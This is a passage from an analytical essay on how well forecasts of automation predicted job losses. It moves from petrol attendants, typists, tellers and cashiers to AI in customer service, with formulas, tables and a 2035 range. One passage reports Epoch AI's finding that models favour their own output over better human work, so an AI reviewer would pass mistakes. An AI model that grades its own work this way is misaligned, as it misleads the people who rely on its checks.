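The bans preserved the occupation. Between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5 percent of pumps in places with a ban were self-service, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. Attendants' share of petrol station workers rose from 43 to 60 percent in New Jersey and Oregon while it fell nationally. The sample in those two states is small, but the difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

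Whether the bans created more jobs in total is less clear, because stations elsewhere added shop staff as they lost attendants. In *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* (Deminski, 2026), a New Jersey radio host blames the ban for keeping the travel-stop chain Buc-ee's out of the state. If he is right, the ban has protected attendants' jobs but also kept out jobs in the chain's shops.

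Oregon ended its ban on self-service gas in 2023, leaving New Jersey as the only state with one, according to CBS News' *New Jersey becomes only state where you can't pump your own gas*. Oregon still requires stations to keep at least half their pumps attended. Drivers who break New Jersey's ban face fines of up to $500. A bill introduced in January 2026 would end the state's ban and stop towns from imposing their own, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047* (2026).

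The public may not support the bill. In a Rutgers University poll reported by News 12 New Jersey, 73 percent of residents did not want to pump their own petrol. Many of them have rarely had to, and petrol is cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania, so the cost of the attendants is easy to overlook. A 1970s forecast based only on what the pump could do would have been right about most of the country but wrong about New Jersey for half a century.

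### Typists and the managers who learned to type

BLS did foresee that office automation would reduce the number of typists, but it projected a loss of 6 percent when the actual loss was 51 percent. The error did not come from misjudging how much office work there would be. The industries that employed typists grew faster than BLS expected, so if it had known the true size of every industry in 2000, it would have projected about 1.1 million typists when there were 482,000. That projection would have been 129 percent too high, instead of 92 percent.

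V, as defined for checkout work, went up, and the jobs disappeared anyway. Word processing software, e-mail and voice mail reduced the need for typing, and managers began to type their own letters. A manager who does this takes over an employee's task, just as a driver does when pumping fuel. No attendant had to stand by, because letters need no age checks and a manager's mistakes don't cause a loss of stock.

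The same technology had much less effect on secretaries' jobs. BLS projected that the number of secretaries outside law and medicine would grow by 13 percent, but it fell by 2 percent. That is a large error for an occupation of nearly three million, but the decline was far smaller than a loss of half the jobs. Typing was most of a typist's job, while secretaries also kept diaries, answered telephones and organised offices. Employers may have renamed some typists as secretaries or clerks, which would exaggerate the contrast. Cashiers are more like secretaries than typists, because they still have other duties when customers do the scanning.

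Travel agents also lost work to their customers. BLS projected that their number would grow by 54 percent, but it fell by 6 percent. Alpert and Auyer note that the assumptions about rising incomes and business travel were correct. However, nobody at BLS had anticipated in 1988 that travellers would book their own trips on the internet.

### Two errors that cancelled out for bank tellers

The teller forecast looks like the best of the three, but Alpert and Auyer's reruns of the projection show two large errors behind it.

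| Industry sizes | Staffing patterns | Error for tellers | Forecast implied for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | Projected | 1.6% | 546,000 |
| Actual | Projected | 18.3% | about 453,000 |
| Projected | Actual | 15.2% | about 639,000 |

The published errors have no plus or minus signs, so the last column relies on the projection for another bank job to infer their direction. BLS projected that banks would employ 129,000 new-accounts clerks, but they employed 111,000. The projection would still have been 14.8 percent off if BLS had used the correct staffing patterns, but only 2.4 percent off if it had used the correct industry sizes. BLS had therefore expected banks to employ about 15 percent more people than they did.

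The same mistake should have made the teller forecast about 15 percent too high. Since it came out slightly low, BLS must also have expected tellers to be too small a share of bank staff, probably because it thought cash machines would replace more of them. (Multiplying the two errors gives a forecast 6 percent too low instead of 1.6 percent, presumably because they varied between kinds of bank.)

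If BLS had corrected only its forecast for banks, it would have projected a 13 percent fall in teller jobs during a period when they grew. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood what the technology would do.

### Cash machines and branches

The first American cash machine appeared at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2015). The number of bank tellers also rose, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

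The economist James Bessen has the best-known explanation. The number of tellers is

tellers = branches × tellers per branch

Cash machines reduce the number of tellers each branch needs. They also make a branch cheaper to run, so banks can afford to open more. If machines cut the tellers per branch by a third, banks need 50% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. The tellers who remained spent more time building relationships with customers, which a machine couldn't do.

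The arithmetic fits what happened, but it doesn't prove that cash machines caused the new branches, because states were also relaxing their limits on branch banking in those years. The number of tellers rose, but more slowly than total employment, which grew by 21.7 percent between 1988 and 2000. If tellers had kept their share of all jobs, there would have been about 636,000 in 2000, some 80,000 more than there were.

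Many people thought ATMs displaced workers, and President Barack Obama cited them as an example of this in June 2011. He was wrong about the past, since the number of bank tellers had grown over the previous four decades, but it was just beginning to fall.

The number of American bank branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009, according to Keil and Ongena's *The demise of branch banking* (2024). It has since fallen by roughly 20,000, the Richmond Fed reports. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the number of remaining tellers at a little over 340,000, nearly 30 percent fewer than in 2010. Measured from the Ford School's figure of 600,000 tellers, the drop would be more than 40 percent. The decline in branches, about 22 percent, would account for most of the smaller drop and about half of the larger one.

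*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the loss of teller jobs to smartphones. Cash machines took over one of the tasks customers brought to a branch, but banking apps give customers less reason to visit at all. Online shopping affects cashiers in the same way. Phones are unlikely to be the only cause, since Keil and Ongena also examine mergers and the financial health of banks, and the number of branches peaked just after the 2008 financial crisis.

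Bessen's account still appears in discussions of new technology, including a Fortune (2026) article about AI that follows tellers only as far as 2010 and so leaves out the later job losses. BLS projects that tellers will lose another 44,700 jobs, or 13 percent, between 2025 and 2035. The forecast that cash machines would replace tellers was wrong for thirty years, but that did not mean tellers' jobs were safe.

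### Piggly Wiggly and the Keedoozle

Two inventions by the grocer Clarence Saunders provide an older test of which self-service ideas last. In 1916 he opened the first Piggly Wiggly store, in Memphis, Tennessee. Until then, clerks in most grocery shops fetched each item from behind the counter and weighed out dry goods from barrels. Saunders gave customers baskets and let them walk among the shelves. His staff only had to stock the shelves and take payment, so he spent less on wages and could charge lower prices. By the 1950s about 80 percent of the American grocery trade was self-service.

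In 1937 he opened the Keedoozle, a more ambitious store in the same city. Customers looked at samples behind glass and put a key into a slot beside each product they wanted. The key recorded their choices on a paper tape. A cashier fed the tape into a reader, which added up the bill and started the conveyor belts that delivered the goods. Prices were 10 to 15 percent below those of other shops.

The store closed within months because the circuits mixed up orders and the conveyors could not keep up at busy times. Saunders tried again in 1939 and 1948 and failed both times for the same reasons. The system was also less automated than it looked. Workers behind the wall put the goods on the belts by hand, rather as people later labelled video for Amazon's checkout-free stores.

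Piggly Wiggly needed hardly any new technology, because customers could pick up a tin and read the label without help. The Keedoozle needed machines to do the picking, and each mistake or breakdown left a customer without groceries. Both offered cheaper food and needed fewer clerks, so a forecaster in 1937 would have done better to compare how often each system would go wrong on a busy Saturday than their novelty or price.

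Piggly Wiggly and the self-service gas pump both left employees to take the money, which helped make cashiering a larger occupation. Self-checkout gives customers part of that work too.

### How good occupational forecasts are overall

The 1988 forecasts were off by an average of 23.2 percent across the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer could compare. Staffing patterns, meaning how industries would use workers, were harder to predict than industry sizes. Using the true industry sizes would have lowered the average error only to 22.6 percent, while using the true staffing patterns would have lowered it to 9.3 percent.

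BLS says it correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in about 70 percent of the 338 occupations. Predicting growth for every occupation would have been almost as accurate, at 69 percent, because 232 of them grew. Of the 106 that shrank, BLS had projected a decline for only 32.

BLS did not always underestimate automation, however. It expected machines to cut the number of hand packers by 12 percent, but the number rose by 60 percent. Across these errors, BLS expected too little change of any kind. It projected that 5 occupations would grow by more than 60 percent, but 39 did.

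In a later check, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares its projections for 2014–24 with a very simple rival, which assumes that every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. The score is

sum over all occupations of |projected share − actual share|

with shares in percentage points, so lower is better. BLS scored 19.6 and the no-change forecast scored 21.1. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation that has too many and once in the one that has too few. Halving the scores therefore gives the share of jobs in the wrong place, which was 9.8 percent for BLS and about 10.6 percent for the rival. All the analysts' research on technology and industries removed about 7 percent of the error.

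BLS's forecasts were closer than the rival's for 475 detailed occupations and further off for 345. BLS's advantage was clearest in office support, where it scored 1.44 against the rival's 2.07 (lower is better), and in factory production, where it scored 0.29 against 0.84. In sales, the group that includes cashiers, the scores were 1.55 and 1.69. BLS also predicted correctly whether 86 percent of the major occupational groups would grow or shrink, but 18 of the 22 groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

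For the 1988 round, the no-change rule, using BLS's projection of total employment, gives 355,000 attendants, 1,136,000 typists and 602,000 tellers, all less accurate than the BLS forecasts. It gives 2,664,000 cashiers, which is 19 percent too low but slightly more accurate than the BLS forecast. Analysts' judgement improved three of the four forecasts, although two of those three were still very inaccurate.

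Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, similarly finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For instance, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. BLS expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, but they began to fall after 2014.

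Doubling or tripling the 6.5 percent loss that BLS projects for cashiers by 2035 may not correct for this, because the factor describes the whole job market and BLS can get the direction wrong for any one occupation. In 1988 it projected declines of at least 4 percent for 51 occupations, but only 25 declined that much, and 21 grew by at least 4 percent. Given that record, cashier jobs could fall by a fifth or not at all.

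## What to change in forecasts of AI and jobs

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs repeat several mistakes made in forecasts about self-checkout, and forecasters can correct each one.

| Error | What happened at the checkout | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Treating what a machine can do as what it will do | Cashiers scored 97 percent for automation, but machines take about a third of American grocery transactions | Forecast the share of the work that will move, in hours |
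| Leaving out supervision | CheckRobot promised one cashier for three to eight lanes, and stores used one for every two | Estimate checking time from systems already in use |
| Counting savings without new losses | Extra missing goods cost the example supermarket about 95 cashier hours a week | Price the errors and subtract them |
| Ignoring customers and the law | New Jersey has kept its petrol attendants since 1949 | Forecast refusal and regulation as separate numbers |
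| Holding the amount of work fixed | Sales growth of about 19 percent would cancel the whole saving | Give a range for demand |
| Giving no date or measure | Frey and Osborne wrote of "perhaps a decade or two" | Name the statistic and the year, and compare with a no-change forecast |
| Taking one reversal as final | Dollar General removed machines while convenience chains were installing them | Assume that companies learn and try again |

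Most of these errors make forecasts of job losses too high. Assuming a reversal is permanent makes them too low, and assuming the amount of work stays fixed can make them too high or too low.

Forecasters in other fields have also made mistakes by relying on what was technically possible. *Predicting Job Loss* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a 1963 BLS forecast that airline hiring would slow because supersonic planes would carry more passengers without a larger fleet. Engineers built supersonic airliners, but hardly any airline bought them. Economists at the AI company Anthropic also cite a well-known estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing.

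Customer service representatives are a good occupation for trying out the corrections. The United States had 2,666,000 of them in 2025, nearly as many as it had cashiers, and companies began using AI for customer service early.

### What AI exposure scores measure

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from an exposure score. For one of the best known, published in 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in the O*NET database for exposure to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A task scores 1 if a model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Office and administrative jobs score 90 percent, which, like the cashiers' 97 percent, is an estimate of what the technology could do.

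Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic tried to get closer to what people use AI for. They matched work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's model, to the same tasks. A task counts as covered if Eloundou's team rated it feasible and it turns up often enough in Claude's traffic. The score for an occupation is then

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight)

Each task gets a weight of 1 if Claude does it on its own, a half if Claude helps a person do it, and 0 if it is not covered. Computing and mathematical jobs score 33 percent on this measure, compared with 94 percent on the theoretical score. Computer programmers rank first among all occupations at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives and then data entry keyers at 67 percent.

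A score of around 70 percent is not an estimate of s, the share of the work that has moved. A task counts as covered once its usage passes a threshold, so a few large companies that send their enquiries through Claude could make it count as covered for the whole occupation. Similarly, FMI's claim that 96 percent of grocers offer self-checkout doesn't show how much of the checkout work has moved. The data behind the score also leave out companies that use other firms' models.

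The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now publishes its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which combines three measures of capability with two of use, one from Anthropic and one that Microsoft researchers built from the company's Copilot assistant. BLS ranked the occupations on each measure, took the median rank for capability and for use, and sorted the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". Because the groups are based on rankings, they show only which jobs are more exposed than others, and they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful for every task.

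BLS says the categories do not forecast employment. The capability measures assume AI no better than it was in mid-2023, which is now very out of date. All five measures also treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks, so they would miss work that complements automation, such as the attendant's work at self-checkout. The "very high" group includes both customer service representatives and web developers, but TechInformed reports that BLS projects employment by 2035 to fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers.

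Massenkoff and McCrory checked their scores against the BLS projections for 2024–34. Occupations with 10 percentage points more coverage had projected growth 0.6 points lower, and the theoretical score alone showed no such link. This gives some support to measuring use, but it compares the scores with other forecasters' predictions, and the more important test is to compare them with what happened to the jobs.

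### Employment in exposed jobs since 2022

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

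The 19 percent is a relative figure, so it would be above zero even if young people's jobs in exposed occupations had held steady while their other jobs grew. But in slides for a January 2026 conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of software developers of that age had fallen 20 percent in absolute terms since late 2022, with a similar pattern in customer service.

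The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025. The team's lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), adds that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding technology companies. These checks matter because interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms then cut hiring.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, agree about the pattern but doubt the cause. They used two public sources and tracked the quantity

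R = [ln(young, exposed) − ln(young, other)] − [ln(older, exposed) − ln(older, other)]

where each entry is a number of workers. R falls when young people lose ground in exposed work relative to older people. In state employment records it fell by 0.178 by the end of 2025, which means that the ratio of young to older workers in exposed industries worsened by about 16 percent relative to other industries. In the monthly household survey it fell by 0.127, or about 12 percent, but the fall shrank to 0.020 and lost statistical significance when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

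They then ran the same calculation on two earlier recessions and their aftermaths, using the same list of exposed industries. R fell by 0.168 after 2001 and by 0.193 after 2008, when no company had a chatbot that could answer customers. Young people evidently lose ground in these industries whenever employers stop hiring. In the earlier episodes, however, exposed employment also fell for older workers, whereas this time it seems to have risen slightly for them, although the estimate is imprecise.

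Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead and found no systematic rise among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Their method would probably detect a difference of about one percentage point. They also found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations has fallen 14 percent since 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Hiring can weaken without raising unemployment, because a graduate who isn't hired may stay at university or take other work.

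Findings from studies of individual employers vary more. Meng and Chen report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring in American firms that adopted AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline linked to adoption among young workers in Denmark. Baird and colleagues found that firms using Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. The results may differ because the studies covered different countries and occupations.

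The concentration among the young fits companies' usual practice of saving labour by leaving vacancies unfilled, as the grocery manager Andrews interviewed did. If companies use AI in the same way, the effect will appear first among young workers. But a hiring freeze for any other reason would produce the same pattern, so the payroll data alone can't show how much of the 19 percent is due to AI. To find out, researchers would need records of when each employer adopted AI and whom it hired afterwards, much like the store-level payrolls that researchers of self-checkout lack.

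### Customer service jobs have fallen faster than BLS projected

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall 5.5 percent between 2024 and 2034, from a starting count of 2,814,000, according to the careers site Wagedex's *Customer Service Representatives*. That would leave about 2,659,000 in 2034. In the next round of projections, the count for 2025 was 2,666,000, so about 96 percent of the ten-year decline had appeared after one year. BLS then projected a further loss of 141,800, or 5.3 percent, by 2035.

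The drop comes mostly from the BLS wage survey, in which the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. Overall employment rose 0.8 percent that year, the Daily Herald reports. Cashier jobs fell only 1.6 percent between the two projection rounds.

AI may not explain all of this. BLS also names older self-service systems and social media, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine. Companies may also have moved some of the work to call centres abroad, which would look the same as automation in American figures. The evidence suggests that employers want fewer representatives, rather than that they can't find them. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that customer service job postings were about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall were above it, and that pay in the occupation has stagnated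 since May 2025. Cashiers' pay, by contrast, rose faster than average as their numbers fell.

### How much of the work AI has taken over

The staff-time formula also applies to customer service. V becomes the volume of enquiries, s is the share of the work that AI handles without a representative, c is a representative's time per enquiry, and a is the staff time that an enquiry still needs when AI handles it.

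Company announcements usually give a share of conversations. At the Danish online bank Lunar, 80 percent of customer sessions end without passing to a human, its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. This probably overstates s. A session also ends without a human when the customer gives up, and some customers who try a chatbot would never have phoned. AI also tends to settle the short enquiries. Suppose each of those would have taken a representative half as long as the ones it passes on. The share of the work that has moved is then

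(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows a larger gap between the two shares. It announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month. By late 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, its chief executive said in a call that CXM (2025) reported. Yet Klarna was still paying outside firms for "the few thousand human agents", as he put it in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If a few thousand means 2,500, the share of the work is

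853 ÷ (853 + 2,500) = 0.25

This is about a quarter at one of the companies best known for replacing support staff with AI.

Most employers had not gone that far. Gartner (2025), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 321 customer service managers in autumn 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. Gartner (2026) later reported on a survey of the same size from the same months, in which 63 percent were reducing staff through attrition and 31 percent had made or planned layoffs by early 2027. The figures are compatible if the later ones include plans, or cuts that managers did not blame on AI. A journalist could still quote one of these results as proof that AI is removing these jobs, or another as proof that it isn't.

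### Checking the answers and paying for mistakes

Companies have underestimated *a* for AI, as they did for self-checkout. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, hiring managers who had eliminated positions because of AI or automation and then filled them again most often said that the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected, or that it could not replace experienced staff's knowledge of the company. The Associated Press reported the survey in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, published by KSL. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has a reason to publicise the result, but people who supervise self-checkouts reported much the same thing. Gartner found that 42 percent of customer service departments were hiring for new AI roles, such as automation analysts. That work also belongs in *a*, even though it will appear in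 the statistics under another occupation.

AI can also change c, the time a representative spends on an enquiry. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, issuing a discount code used to take about 15 screens and 10 minutes, but an adviser can now do it by typing a request. The company says its AI tools have cut the time per case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Few companies will match this, because L'Oréal started from a very slow system. AI also pushes c up, as happened at the staffed tills, because it settles the simple enquiries and leaves people with harder, longer ones.

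Wrong answers are the equivalent of missed scans, and company announcements rarely price them. Take an enquiry that used to cost a representative ten minutes. At the median wage of $44,770 a year, or about $21.50 an hour, that is $3.59 of paid time. If a person spends one minute checking each answer that AI gives, the company saves $3.23. Suppose a bad mistake, such as a wrong refund or a customer who leaves, costs $50 (an illustrative figure). Then

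3.23 ÷ 50 = 0.065

so one bad mistake in every 15 enquiries cancels the saving, before the company has paid for the software. One in 100 would cost only 50 cents per enquiry. A forecaster therefore needs the error rate, and should remember that the representatives made mistakes too. Only the extra ones count.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna is the usual example of a reversal. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in February 2025 that AI could already do all the jobs people do. In May he said the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began a trial in which people answer customers from home during hours they choose, so that a customer can always reach a person.

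Klarna did not fully reverse its move to AI. It hoped that the new workers would replace its outsourced ones, and it kept its policy of not filling vacancies elsewhere in the company. The AI assistant also took on more work during the same year. A forecaster who counted Klarna as a failure of AI in May 2025 would have been wrong about the company's direction by November.

Other companies have also had to restore jobs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of those workers or regretted the decision. About two thirds had done neither, though companies have good reason to keep quiet about such reversals.

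The software company Salesforce made a deeper cut than Klarna. The trade site Customer Experience Dive reports that Salesforce reduced its support staff by 44 percent, from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, and credited AI. Salesforce sells AI for customer service, so crediting AI also promotes its product, but the company did cut the jobs.

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. This forecast is better than most because it has a date. But a new title may put the worker in a different occupation, as happened to petrol attendants who became cashiers, so the count of customer service representatives could keep falling even as the same people return to similar work.

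### A low and a high case for 2035

The share s is easier to estimate as a product of three numbers:

s = share of the work at companies that use AI × share of it that customers let AI handle × share of that which AI settles

If these are 80, 70 and 80 percent, s is about 45 percent, so AI does less than half the work even though each number looks high by itself.

Separating them lets the forecast account for customers' refusal and for the law. In a Gartner survey of 5,801 Americans in early 2025, 54 percent trusted people more than AI for product recommendations, and 32 percent trusted AI more. Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, because shoppers who prefer a cashier still use the machine when the queue is long. But if a law gave every customer the right to deal with a human, refusal would cap s however good the software became. Klarna has voluntarily promised its customers that option.

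The table below gives a range for each number in 2035, relative to 2025. In the low case, the average employer reaches Klarna's estimated share of 25 percent. In the high case, 90 percent of the work is at companies that reach Lunar's estimated 67 percent, so s is 60 percent. Enquiries grow by 2 percent a year in the low case and not at all in the high case. The ranges for c and a are judgements. The last column shows how the number of jobs changes when one number moves across its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

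| | Low case | Midpoint | High case | Change in jobs if only this varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries, V (2025 = 1) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.00 | −29% to −42% |
| Share of the work moved to AI, s | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.60 | −21% to −50% |
| Staff time per enquiry, c (2025 = 1) | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −23% to −48% |
| Staff time per AI-handled enquiry, a | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −31% to −40% |
| **Change in jobs, 2025–35** | **+8%** | **−35%** | **−69%** | |

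For the midpoint, the calculation is

1.11 × [(1 − 0.425) × 0.90 + 0.425 × 0.15] = 0.645

The result assumes that jobs fall in proportion to hours, and that the new s adds to whatever AI was already doing in 2025. The two outer cases are unlikely, because each needs all four numbers to fall on the same side. Still, the range is very wide, in large part because of s and c. For cashiers, growth in sales mattered most.

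BLS's projected loss of 5.3 percent is inside the range, but close to the low end. With the other numbers at their midpoints, the loss would be that small only if AI took over about 6 percent of the work or the volume of enquiries grew by 63 percent. The midpoint of the range is equivalent to a fall of about 4 percent a year, a little slower than the latest annual fall. BLS's projection is equivalent to about half a percent a year, which would mean that the decline almost stops.

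That may be too pessimistic about jobs, because the values of s come from two firms that chose to publicise their results, and a forecaster should expect weaker results from an average employer today. It may instead be too optimistic, because the values are for 2035, and AI will have had ten years to improve.

### Where AI differs from self-checkout

AI software spreads more easily than self-checkout machines because a supermarket has to buy each machine and find floor space for it, while a company can connect an AI model to the chat window it already has.

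Organisations can still be slow to adopt AI. Experts told the Associated Press that many companies have never fully written down how they process data or keep their books. An AI system can't follow a procedure that only the staff know, so the company has to write it down first. Supermarkets had an easier start with self-checkout because packaged goods already had barcodes.

AI also improves within months, so a forecast about it can go out of date before anyone has tested it. Self-checkout has changed far less. A machine today works much like Schneider's 1992 design and loses about as large a share of its sales as in 2018. The capability measures in the BLS classification date from 2023, and even the 2025 surveys of managers describe older models than companies use now. A forecaster should record the date of every value of s and a, and expect a company that gave up on one model to try a better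 one.

It is less certain that AI can take over the checking. If one AI system could reliably review the work of another, a would fall towards zero, as it did at the petrol pump. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. The models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. An AI supervisor with that bias would approve many of the mistakes it was meant to catch. However, an answer to a customer's question about a late parcel is easier to check than research, because the company's records show where the parcel is.

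The most important difference is that self-checkout passes the scanning to the customer, while AI answers the customer's question itself. If it does so well, companies save more, customers wait less, and AI is not a "so-so technology" in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense. Customers also have less reason to refuse it. Lunar says that 70 percent of customers whose sessions end without a human give the top rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. The comparison favors AI, because the bank's representatives also handled the difficult cases. When AI frustrates customers, though, some of the work does pass to them, since they have to rephrase the question or argue with a chatbot.

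AI also affects many occupations at once. A cashier who lost hours at the till could move to stocking shelves, but the office jobs that a customer service representative might move to are shrinking too. BLS expects office and administrative work as a whole to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035. A job count for one occupation gives little information about whether its workers have other jobs to move to.

For these reasons, the self-checkout record probably understates how fast AI can replace workers. Petrol attendants and typists, who each lost more than half their jobs in twelve years, are a better guide to the fast end of the range.

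### Slow diffusion or rapid loss

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slow. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from adopting those products. Invention can be very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and laws adapt. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because the owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would keep *a* in the formula well above zero.

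The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reasons similarly in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026). It says that assuming a historical pace of change has generally worked, partly because employers need time to fit new technology into their business. BLS also assumes full employment in the target year. It explains in its technical note that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change. Because BLS assumes full employment, its projections can't show mass unemployment and shouldn't be cited as evidence that it won't happen.

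Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed, its breadth, and how quickly developers fix its weaknesses. His company sells the technology, which might lead him to overestimate it, although a warning about job losses is unlikely to appeal to workers.

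Unlike Frey and Osborne's 97 percent, Amodei's forecast has a date and one clear measure, unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that unemployment would rise from 4 percent to 13 percent if employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, which gives a sense of the forecast's size. By June 2026, a year into the forecast's five-year window, nothing close to that had happened, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found no widespread displacement. The 19 percent gap for young workers is in the direction Amodei expected, but it is a relative gap and well short of the half he forecast. Official statistics have no category for "entry-level white-collar jobs," so only the unemployment part is easy to check.

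Recent tests of the technology don't fully support either side. In Epoch AI's test, none of the six models met the group's standard for its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. An average of 82 percent doesn't mean Epoch AI could cut 82 percent of its staff, because someone still has to find and fix the remaining faults. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and plenty of paid work has a lower standard than Epoch AI's.

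The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate forecasting record) said 2047. Customer service workers could still lose their jobs to AI before the 2040s, because the milestone also requires AI to outdo excellent lawyers and engineers, and an occupation can lose most of its jobs to a system that is only as good as its average worker.

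So the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly s will rise and how far a will fall. Customer service is one of the first occupations where they can compare predictions with a job count, and the table applies each forecast to it. The version of Amodei's forecast used here has half the jobs disappearing by 2030. This goes further than he did, because he was talking about entry-level jobs and not every representative has one. The no-change forecast keeps the occupation's share of all jobs constant. All the figures for 2028 assume a steady rate of change.

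| Forecast | Representatives in 2028 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warning, applied to this occupation | 1.76 million | |
| High case | 1.88 million | 0.83 million |
| Midpoint | 2.34 million | 1.72 million |
| BLS | 2.62 million | 2.52 million |
| No change in share of jobs | 2.69 million | 2.76 million |
| Low case | 2.73 million | 2.89 million |

Even in the high case, jobs disappear more slowly than Amodei's warning would require. Adoption often starts slowly and then speeds up, so a count of 2.6 million jobs in 2028 could still be consistent with the midpoint for 2035. A count below 2.4 million would be hard to reconcile with the BLS projection, and a count above 2.7 million would mean that the 2024–25 decline had reversed.
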